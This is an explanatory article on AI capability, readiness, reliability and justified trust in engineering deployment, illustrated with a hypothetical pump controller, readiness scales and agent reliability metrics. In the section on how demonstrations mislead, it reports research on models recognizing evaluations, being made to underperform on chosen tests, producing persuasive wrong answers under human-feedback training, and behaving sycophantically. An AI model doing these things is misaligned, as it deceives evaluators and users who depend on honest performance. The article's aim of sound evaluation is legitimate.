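# AI capability and justified trust in engineering deployment

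## What capability, readiness, reliability and justified trust mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do under some test conditions, usually reported by developers as a success rate or a best result. Trust in a system is justified when people rely on it no more than the evidence for its performance in a given use supports. In engineering, high capability in tests often does not justify trust in service, because a test covers a limited set of chosen cases, while a product or plant must handle whatever cases arise over years of use by different operators. Autopilots and process controllers raised the same problem decades ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from reliability engineering (the study of how often and why things fail), human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and assurance (the practice of arguing from evidence that a system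 is acceptable).

Capability concerns whether a system can do the task at all. Deployment readiness concerns whether a particular configuration, with its operators and safeguards, is fit for a stated use. Reliability concerns how often the system will fail. Justified trust concerns how far someone may rely on it. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### AI in the plant and AI in the design office

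*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a paper on adapting established reliability methods to AI, distinguishes embedded systems from assistants. Embedded systems couple perception and prediction to physical control, while assistants generate advice or content for a user who still makes the decision. In engineering, an embedded system might move a valve in a plant or steer a vehicle, and an assistant might produce calculations, drawings or code.

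The difference affects when an error does harm and who has a chance to catch it. A wrong command to a valve immediately affects one piece of equipment, while a wrong stress calculation by an AI does no harm until someone builds from it, and then every unit built from that design has the same fault. This leaves time to check the calculation, but it may look finished and correct. Pan and colleagues cite a report that the consultancy Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently AI-generated. The report was not an engineering document, but a calculation that cites a design code could go wrong in the same way.

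Some systems fall between the two. In another example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The technician then takes the wrong action on a real machine, although no single component appears to have failed. AI-written control code also changes category when an engineer loads it into a controller.

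Engineers can count exposure in demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act or decide, such as a control decision in a plant or a calculation, drawing or code change in a design office.

### What a test result covers

In a hypothetical plant, an AI sets the speed of the cooling-water pumps, making 20 decisions a day. Engineers tested it on 200 recorded cases. It chose the correct speed in 194, and none of the 6 errors would have damaged a pump. The plant's owner will allow at most one damaging command to be carried out per 10,000 decisions.

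The 97% success rate measures capability. It is also good evidence of concept validity, meaning that the approach can work in principle, because the AI's inputs evidently hold enough information to choose a pump speed. How much more it supports depends on the 200 cases. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends pairing accuracy figures with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and with details of the test method. If all 200 cases came from mild weather with every sensor working, the 97% applies only to those conditions.

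Deployment readiness covers more than the model. The closest term in the standards is validation, which NIST, quoting an ISO definition, describes as confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The same pump controller may therefore be ready for one plant but not for the plant next door. Pan and colleagues are stricter and call for measured results for the exact configuration that goes into service. They also want any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow to be recorded and the affected parts retested.

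People belong to the configuration too. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) find that the usual technology readiness levels (a nine-step scale of maturity) are incomplete for military AI systems. Their test of readiness includes the state of the data, oversight arrangements and operator training. They point out that an advanced targeting assistant is useless if its operators ignore it or cannot use it. For the pumps, an assessor would want to know which model version is running, which sensors feed it, who is on shift at night, and what the pumps do if the AI stops responding.

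High capability is neither enough for readiness nor always necessary. If a wrong speed could only waste a little electricity, 97% might be ample.

### Reliability as a claim in three parts

The International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia entry *reliability* (2015) gives the classical definition of reliability as the probability of performing as required over a time interval (t1, t2), under given conditions. These conditions include stress levels, mode of operation and maintenance. A companion Electropedia entry, also titled *reliability* (2015), allows the interval to be measured in units other than hours, such as operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear. The interval can therefore also be counted in demands.

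Suppose that each demand fails with the same probability *p*, and that failures are independent of one another. The probability of getting through *n* demands without a failure is then

R(n) = (1 − p)^n

At 20 decisions a day, the pump controller makes 7,300 decisions a year. If it just meets the owner's limit of *p* = 0.0001, the formula gives a probability of 0.9999^7300, or about 0.48, that it will complete a year without a damaging command. In practice, failures often cluster, since a faulty sensor can spoil 20 decisions in a row, and the formula is then only a rough guide.

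A success rate on a test set does not give *p*. Pan and colleagues argue more generally that capability metrics do not measure the probability that a system will perform correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, across repeated demands. They consider a reliability claim meaningful only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence.

The failure definition determines which events count. In the pump example, the record shows 6 failures in 200, equivalent to 300 per 10,000, if any wrong speed is a failure, but none if only a damaging command is. The owner's limit concerns damage, so the second count is the relevant one, but somebody has to write that definition down before the counting starts. The limit covers only damaging commands that are "carried out", not those an interlock blocks, so it applies to the AI together with its safeguards. Pan and colleagues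 also want the definition to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorized actions, even when the outcome is right.

Their own worked example shows how hard it is to choose an event. It uses records of self-driving cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, and the event is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode. Disengagements are easy to count, but they are not crashes, and counting them misses hazardous driving in which nobody took over.

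The operating envelope states the inputs, conditions and users for which the claim holds. In road vehicles and aviation, it is called the operational design domain. Pan and colleagues also include expected drift in conditions and any hostile conditions. The evidence combines tests before deployment with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it stays valid only while the conditions in the envelope remain materially the same.

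The claim for the pumps is that this plant, with this model version and these safeguards and operators, carries out at most one damaging speed command per 10,000 decisions.

| Part of the claim | What the owner can write now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | A speed command that damages a pump and that the plant carries out. Engineers count other wrong speeds separately. | A rule for judging whether a command is damaging |
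| Operating envelope | One plant, its present pumps and sensors, 20 decisions a day, a fixed model version with its safeguards and operators | The range of loads, temperatures and sensor faults for which the claim holds |
| Evidence | 200 recorded cases: 194 correct, 6 wrong, none damaging | Results from live operation, and far more cases |

The last entry follows because 200 cases amount to ten days of decisions, while 10,000 decisions take 500 days. A clean record on the 200 cases therefore cannot by itself show that the owner's limit is met.

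ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on assurance vocabulary, calls for two more details. It defines a claim as a true-false statement that limits the value of some property, the uncertainty about that value, and the period for which the statement applies. The owner therefore still has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable and how long the claim should stand before someone renews it.

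### Trust, trustworthiness and grounds for confidence

In everyday speech, people use "trust" to mean both how they feel about a machine and how trustworthy it is. Human factors researchers distinguish the two. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

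Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for military testers, describes it as how much someone *should* trust a thing. It varies with the goal, the surroundings and the level of risk. NIST treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, alongside other characteristics such as safety and security. A pump controller that never errs would not be trustworthy if any intruder on the network could take it over.

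Operators cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from cues. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) lists performance metrics and documentation among these cues. The 97% figure is one such cue, and an operator may infer far more from it than 200 cases can support.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and what the automation can do. (They call what it can do its "capabilities", a looser use of the word than the one for test results.) Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust, and it leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's abilities leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

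Trust can also be calibrated to the individual functions and modes of a system. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between them. The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, shows what can happen without it. Its success against missiles was poor evidence that it could recognize friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander report that in the Iraq war of 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three allied aircrew. Its operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system. Tests before the war had included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories. In the war itself, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands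 of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Razin and Alexander blame a combination of factors, including confidence built up by earlier successes.

Well-matched trust is not necessarily justified, because the match can be luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, and proposes a causal test of whether the trust would fall if someone made the model less trustworthy. An operator who trusts the pump controller because its display looks professional would also trust a worse controller with the same display, so the trust is unwarranted even if the controller happens to be good.

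Justified trust for a deployment decision also depends on the owner's evidence. The pump controller might in fact issue one damaging command in a million, but the owner is not justified in relying on that rate until someone has shown it. ISO/IEC/IEEE similarly define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds, and add that greater dependence on a system calls for stronger grounds. More testing can therefore be worth paying for even when it leaves the estimated failure rate unchanged, because it makes the owner more certain of the estimate. The usual place to set out such grounds is an assurance case, a structured argument with its evidence.

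There is less agreement about what grounds are sufficient for trusting AI. Browne and Bailey look for statistical and empirical evidence across a range of scenarios, and ask whether the error rate is tolerable in the role. A 5% error rate is more serious in a system that controls a lethal weapon than in one that makes recommendations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from a more demanding tradition, in which engineers must have a near-complete understanding of how a critical system works. Machine learning, which derives a system's behaviour from examples, does not provide that understanding. They prefer to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that check or limit its output. They accept that this approach has limits, because a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to perceive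 other vehicles. Guarding the pumps should be easier, provided that ordinary instruments can measure whatever makes a speed dangerous.

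## Judging what a demonstration has shown

The 200-case pump test is a proof of concept. It does not show whether the AI would choose suitable speeds in the running plant on the hottest day of the year with a broken temperature sensor. Engineers commonly describe how close a technology is to being ready for deployment using technology readiness levels, a scale that began in the American space programme. The scale ranks a technology by how complete the tested version was and how closely the test conditions resembled real use.

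### The nine technology readiness levels

A NASA researcher produced the first version of the scale, with seven levels, in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The scale now has nine levels. The table follows NASA's definitions for software and the evidence NASA requires at each level, both taken from the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008).

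| Level | Completeness of the software | Where engineers test it | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles and mathematics | No test yet | Peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research |
| 2 | A stated but speculative application, with basic principles coded | Experiments on synthetic data | A description of the application, its feasibility and its benefit |
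| 3 | Separate components with limited functions | Laboratory studies and simulation | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Key components joined together | Laboratory | Performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | End-to-end software, connected to existing systems or simulations of them | Relevant environment | Performance that agrees with predictions, and a definition of scaling requirements |
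| 6 | A prototype, partly integrated with existing hardware and software | Full-scale, realistic problems in a relevant environment | Performance that agrees with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype with all key functions, well integrated | Operational environment | Performance that agrees with predictions |
| 8 | The complete system, with user, training and maintenance documents | Simulated operational scenarios | Performance that verifies predictions |
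| 9 | The complete system, with engineering support in place | Actual operation | Results from operation |

The "relevant environment" at levels 5 and 6 lies between the laboratory and the real plant. GAO expects assessors to base it on the aspects of the operational environment that put the technology at risk. For the pumps, these would include heatwaves, sudden changes in load and faulty sensors. NASA requires a written definition of this environment to complete level 4, so a team that has not listed such conditions cannot properly claim level 5.

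Agencies define the levels differently, so a number alone can mislead. NASA's title for level 6 refers to an "operational" environment, but its description refers only to a "relevant" one. At level 7, NASA and the US Department of Defense require a prototype in the operational environment. The Department of Energy accepts a full-scale prototype that runs on simulants, which stand in for the waste its plants process, and doesn't require the actual system to run on actual waste until level 8. Its level 9 is stricter than NASA's because it requires operation over the full range of expected conditions, whereas NASA accepts success in an actual mission. A reviewer told that a product is "at level 7" should ask which agency's definition the developer used.

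GAO wants a technology to reach at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before an agency starts developing a product around it. Its audits include several programmes that started sooner. When the US government committed to a new generation of polar-orbiting environmental satellites, only 1 of the 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that one technology was less mature than its assessors had believed. The programme's costs rose and its schedule slipped. GAO also warns that a readiness assessment identifies gaps in the evidence but does not measure the risk they create.

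### Where the pump test stands on the scale

The pump test belongs at level 3 because the AI ran by itself on recordings and no command reached a pump. To reach level 4, the engineers would have to connect the model to the sensor inputs, the control software and the interlock on a test bench. At level 5, they would run the whole chain against a simulated plant with heatwaves and failing sensors. At level 6, they would add full-scale problems and some of the plant's own equipment, and at level 7 they would test a prototype in the plant itself.

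Using recordings from a real plant does not justify a higher level, because a recording cannot respond to the AI's commands. If the AI runs a real pump too slowly, the water warms and the next reading changes, so the AI makes its next decision from a worse position. In a recording, the next reading is the same whatever the AI chooses. The 200 cases therefore tested 200 separate choices and provide little evidence of how the AI would recover from its own mistakes.

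A higher level would not answer the owner's question either, because the scale does not specify a failure rate. A prototype that ran the pumps for one mild week would have worked in the operational environment and could support a claim to level 7. But it would have made only 140 decisions, fewer than in the recorded test and far too few to check the owner's limit.

### Why the scale fits AI badly

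Browne and Bailey argue that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution, the range and mix of examples it learned from. A target-recognition system may excel in clear weather but fail in fog, and one that learned mostly from desert images may struggle in a jungle. A single field demonstration can easily miss such a weakness because it usually takes place in one kind of weather and terrain. Browne and Bailey say that mechanical systems typically fail in more predictable and repeatable ways.

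An ordinary pump that worked in spring can fail in a heatwave, just as a learned model can fail in conditions unlike those it was tested in. The more important difference is that engineers can choose better tests for the pump. An engineer who understands a bearing knows that heat and load matter, and can test it at the extremes of both. With a learned model, nobody can be sure which features of the input matter. Browne and Bailey cite a finding by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the limits of a model's competence are difficult to anticipate.

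The same difficulty affects NASA's evidence requirements. From level 3 upwards, engineers have to compare test results with what their analysis predicted. Agreement shows both that the technology worked and that the engineers understand it. They can use physics to predict how a bearing will perform, but for a learned model the best available prediction is often just the score from an earlier test. If both tests used similar data, their agreement adds little evidence.

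A readiness level can also go out of date. Browne and Bailey point out that retraining or drift can make an AI system unready after it enters service. A certificate of level 7 should therefore include the model version and the date.

### Readiness scales designed for AI

Browne and Bailey would keep staged levels but add five criteria, each with a minimum standard. Alignment is how closely the system's objectives and behaviour match its commanders' intentions and the rules they must follow. Justified confidence means evidence that the system performs reliably in varied and stressful conditions. Governance covers oversight throughout the system's life, including version control, monitoring and a way to switch it off. Data readiness concerns whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use. Human readiness concerns whether operators and commanders have the training and procedures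 to use the system well.

These criteria would expose gaps that the ordinary scale misses. The pump AI might save electricity at the cost of extra wear, which is an alignment problem even if every speed is within limits. But the minimum standards are hard to set, and Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement. Browne and Bailey would also allow a system with a partial shortfall into service in an urgent case, if commanders knew about the shortfall.

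Browne and Bailey argue that existing tools make the framework feasible, but they report no trial of it. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe case studies from a related paper by Browne and other colleagues, in which commercially mature systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale scored as low as level 1 on an AI scale with the same five criteria. The two scales can therefore disagree sharply, but someone would have to track how the systems performed in service to find out which scale was the better guide.

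Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, propose a scale from 0 to 9 in which the data become more realistic as the level rises. Level 0 is theory and may involve no data. At level 1, researchers use small samples or synthetic data, and at level 2 they use simulated environments or public benchmarks to produce a "proof of principle". At level 3 they improve the code. A proof of concept comes only at level 4, which requires real, representative data. At level 5 the model becomes one module of a larger process, at level 6 its code reaches product quality, and at level 7 engineers integrate it with existing production systems. At level 8 they test the system in its final form under expected conditions, including in shadow mode, where the AI receives live inputs but its outputs control nothing. Level 9 is deployment with continuous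 monitoring.

Each level ends in a review, and the panel widens as the levels rise, from the head of the laboratory to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product. A system takes the level of its least mature part, so a well-tested pump model with an untested sensor interface would be rated at the interface's level. Any change to a component in service sends the system back to level 7 or lower. The pump recordings are real data, which meets one condition of level 4, but they are not representative if they all came from mild weather.

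Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven and support the claim with accounts of their own projects, such as inspecting brain tissue and metal surfaces. Those accounts show that teams can follow the process, but not how the same projects would have turned out without it.

Vasquez and colleagues combine Lavin's scale with two others into a rule for grading a written description of an AI project:

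L = min(E, c₁, …, c₆, r)

Here *E* is the level that the most realistic test supports. Each *c* is a cap of 9, 6 or 4, depending on how serious a gap the description shows in one of six areas: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge and the learning method. The last term, *r*, is 7 for a regulated application without certification and 9 otherwise. Suppose a generous reviewer gives the pump test *E* = 5 because its data are real. If the test report shows that every case came from mild weather, and the reviewer treats this as a serious gap in data quality, the cap is 4 and the result is 4, however high the success rate.

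Under this rule, a description that omits a subject is not capped for the omission. This is sensible for software that can only read a text, but a plant owner can ask questions and should be stricter. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, treats missing evidence as a reason to withhold approval. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai and the paper promotes a product of that name, but the principle is sound without the product.

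Vasquez and colleagues also grade a project at the level of generality that its developers claim, following work for the European Commission that found only narrow AI applications reach high readiness. The claim that the AI "can control cooling pumps" would therefore generally earn a lower readiness level than the claim that it can choose their speeds in mild weather. Narrowing a claim takes no extra work and makes the remaining gaps easier to see.

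### How demonstrations mislead

Even an honestly run demonstration can suggest more than it has shown. The table lists six common problems, the records that help a reviewer find them, and how each might appear in the pump test.

| Problem | What to ask for | Possible form in the pump test |
|---|---|---|
| Selected runs | A log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | The engineers trained several versions and reported the best |
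| Test items seen in training | The dates and origins of the training and test data | Test cases come from the same days as the training records |
| Faulty grading | The marking rule and a sample of marked answers | "Correct" means whatever speed the operator chose, even if the operator was wrong |
| Human clean-up | Raw inputs and outputs, and the staff time spent on each case | An engineer repaired odd readings before the AI received them |
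| Missing parts of the job | A step-by-step account of the job as people now do it | The AI never had to decide when to hand control to an operator |
| Cleaner data than in service | An unedited sample of live data | The recordings leave out the hours when sensors failed |

Selection matters because two copies of the same design can behave differently. Lavin and colleagues note that random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run, have a massive effect on deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer who trains ten copies and shows the best one has not shown how an eleventh would perform. A complete log reveals the selection, and repeated runs show how much performance varies.

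When a system has seen the test items in training, it may recall the answers instead of working them out. The same can happen when the test items are only similar to the training items. Conditions in a plant change little from one hour to the next, so if engineers split the records at random between training and testing, nearly every test case will closely resemble a training case. Testing on records from later months than the training data avoids most of this problem.

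A related problem is that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how institutions should authorize AI, cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites van der Weij and colleagues, who found that developers can prompt or train a model to underperform on chosen tests. Reviewers can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a demonstration as in real use, though neither result shows that a given model behaves differently.

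Grading goes wrong when something other than good work can earn a high score. One of the theses that Vasquez and colleagues graded was about detecting tomatoes, and its author admitted that the classes in the real validation images were unbalanced. A system can score well on such a set by handling only the common class. If 195 of the 200 pump cases required the same speed, a controller that always ran at that speed would score 97.5% and beat the AI. The reviewer should therefore check how well the simplest possible method does on the same cases.

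Human help can be a legitimate part of a system's design, as long as the reviewer credits the result to the human and the software together. Lavin and colleagues give a sample record card for a system that examines brain tissue, which lists a classification accuracy above 0.97. According to the card, a medical expert selects data points partway through the process, and the system must include that expert. Quoting the accuracy figure without mentioning the expert would therefore misdescribe the system.

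The card also lists a key assumption that the images in service come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. If the imaging source changed, the team would have to retrain the full model. In a plant, a maintenance crew might replace a temperature sensor with another make without knowing that this takes the AI outside its tested conditions.

A system can be publicly available and still not do the whole job. In another thesis in the test by Vasquez and colleagues, the developer had put an image-analysis model on a public cloud service. One of the language models grading the project treated this as an operational prototype and proposed level 7. Vasquez and colleagues object that a reachable service is not a pilot with real users, and their rule kept the final level at 4 because of a gap elsewhere. Human assessors make similar mistakes. GAO found that the US Navy's 2015 assessment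 of its Columbia-class submarine did not identify several technologies as critical, and so understated the programme's technical risk.

A reviewer can identify a limitation and still fail to lower the grade for it. When Vasquez and colleagues had a single language model grade ten theses on a version of the ordinary scale adapted to AI, six received level 7. One of these had reconstructed only one physical object with a real stereo camera. The model's assessment included the doubt this left about wider use, but the grade was still level 7. Under the researchers' own rule, with a separate language model checking each area, the same thesis received level 5 and the average fell from 6.2 to 4.5. Few graduate theses are close to deployment, which suggests the lower grades are more plausible, but the experiment cannot show that they are right because there were no expert grades for comparison. A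 human reviewer can avoid the same error by deciding in advance which limitations will lower the level.

### Passing a test and doing acceptable work

Even a fair test may measure something different from what the user needs. Lavin and colleagues want developers at the proof-of-concept stage to add measures that matter to the user alongside the usual research metrics. In their tissue-inspection project, domain experts pointed out that the usual balance between false alarms and missed cases did not apply to certain rare cases. For the pumps, one measure that matters to the user would be how often operators had to step in.

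When people grade a model's answers, they can mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Konrad and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The study found that this training could make wrong answers on complex question-answering and programming tasks more convincing to human evaluators. A rising approval score may therefore partly reflect the evaluators' growing difficulty in spotting errors. For engineering work, running the code, checking the calculation by another method or measuring the part is safer than asking reviewers whether the output looks right.

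Such problems have also reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with them and flattered them excessively. Konrad and colleagues connect the episode with research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers.

A component can also pass its own test without improving the final result. In a clinical study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Basu and colleagues found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well they could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. Similarly, a demonstration that the pump AI "detects" overheating would not show that it changes the pump's speed in response, which is what the owner needs.

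The most direct comparison is between work finished with the AI and work finished without it. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to an AI system. Productivity and quality improved on many consulting tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. That figure applies to the AI those consultants used and may not hold for later ones, but the reversal between similar-looking tasks shows the risk of inferring performance on one from performance on another. Konrad and colleagues conclude that institutions should authorize a specific use rather than a model in general. An engineering firm could run the same comparison by having some teams prepare calculations with the AI and others without it, then giving all the calculations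 to checkers who do not know which teams used it.

### What early demonstrations are good for

Developers can fairly object that many of these demands are too heavy for an early demonstration. A demonstration is the easiest way to reject a bad idea. If the pump AI had chosen the wrong speed in 80 of the 200 cases, the owner could have dropped it without building a test bench or a simulated plant. Failure in easy conditions is strong evidence against an idea, even though success in them is only modest evidence for it. A team that had to prove its data representative and its operators trained before the first experiment would try fewer ideas and take longer to abandon the poor ones.

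People who design readiness scales largely accept this. Lavin and colleagues consider NASA's full process overkill for machine learning and think their own lighter version may be too much for simple uses. At their level 1, they encourage researchers to work quickly and discourage full test coverage of the code. Browne and Bailey concede that an AI may need thousands of simulated trials, which take time and money, and they suggest a lighter form of their framework for low-risk systems. Some of the experts GAO consulted feared that managers would stop checking if every routine check had to meet the standard of a formal assessment. GAO responds by letting teams run their own lighter assessments as they work and keeping the full process for major commitments.

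Two cases in GAO's guide suggest when an early start is reasonable. The US Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft entered development in May 2004 with none of its four critical technologies mature. Programme officials had identified a mature backup for each that would still let the aircraft meet its minimum requirements. By 2008 they had replaced one of the four with backups, and the programme was meeting or exceeding its targets for cost, schedule and performance. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, a network of 14 weapon systems, still had critical technologies at low readiness levels after nearly five years and $12 billion. The government later cancelled it, partly because of weak oversight. The two programmes differed greatly in size, so the comparison proves little by itself, but the backups meant that the Navy's programme did not depend on the immature technologies working.

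The pump owner has a similar option. The AI could run in the plant now, on live readings, with its commands going only to a log while the existing controller kept running the pumps. That would cost little, put no pump at risk and collect data from the hot days and sensor faults that the recordings may lack.

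## Measuring whether good performance repeats

A log of the pump AI's choices would show how often it picks a correct speed, but not whether it would pick the same speed again under the same conditions. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, each score 80% on the same ten tasks. Agent A always completes the same eight tasks and fails the other two, while Agent B completes each task 80% of the time.

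If we know which two tasks A fails, we can give those to a person and leave the rest to A. We can't do that with B, because it may fail any task on any day. Running each task only once is not enough to distinguish the two agents.

Outcome consistency measures the difference. Testers run each task several times and find *p*, the share of runs that succeed. They then average the following quantity over all the tasks:

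outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when a task succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². For A, every *p* is 0 or 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. For B, every *p* is 0.8, so its outcome consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

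### At least one success, or success every time

Two common measures of repeated runs are pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on a task and the runs are independent, its pass@5 is over 99.99% and its pass^5 is 59%. The table shows both measures for agents A and B.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | At least one success in 5 runs | Success in all 5 runs |
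|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |

B does far better than A on one measure and far worse on the other. The right measure depends on whether someone can recognize a good result before using it. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run B five times and keep a version that passes, so B is the more useful agent there. A plant owner can't try five pump speeds and keep the best, so the owner needs the measure of how often an agent succeeds on every run.

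Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all repeated trials succeed. They define failure broadly, so a run that finds the right answer but deletes a file along the way does not count as a success.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, is the most detailed attempt to measure these properties. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and divides them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

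| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
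| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool interfaces, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy after rewording of the instructions, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
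| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they do occur |

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests has a prompt robustness of 60/80, or 0.75. Because the metric compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording makes the agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, the score is still 1.

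Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks to check. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score roughly 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying how often violations occur by their average severity, then subtracting the result from one. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise broke no rule would still score 0.99. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

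Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score is not a measure of reliability in the classical sense. Classical reliability requires a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and stated operating conditions, and they argue that none of these is settled for agents that may encounter any web page or instruction. The pump AI has a much narrower job, so its owner can settle all three. The owner can use the twelve metrics to look for weaknesses, but still has to calculate a failure rate separately.

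### How the Princeton group tested 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released over about 24 months up to May 2026. The GAIA set they used has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Its airline set has 50 tasks, but the researchers kept only 26 because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

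They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Results still varied. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on a provider's servers can change an output.

To test how the agent handled differently worded prompts, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times with the typos and abbreviations of real users. To test how it handled changes in its environment, they renamed data fields, for example, and switched from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records of each run for broken rules and rate how serious any errors were.

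In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. But in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore persists through all three retries with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.105. If the code ran as published, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

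### What improved and what did not

Newer models are much more accurate than older ones, but Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly by comparison. Averaged over the two benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

Readers can use the Google page in Princeton's *Provider* listings to compare two models from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash (released in April 2025) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (released in May 2026).

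| Measure | GAIA: 2.5 Flash | GAIA: 3.5 Flash | τ-bench: 2.5 Flash | τ-bench: 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Action order | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
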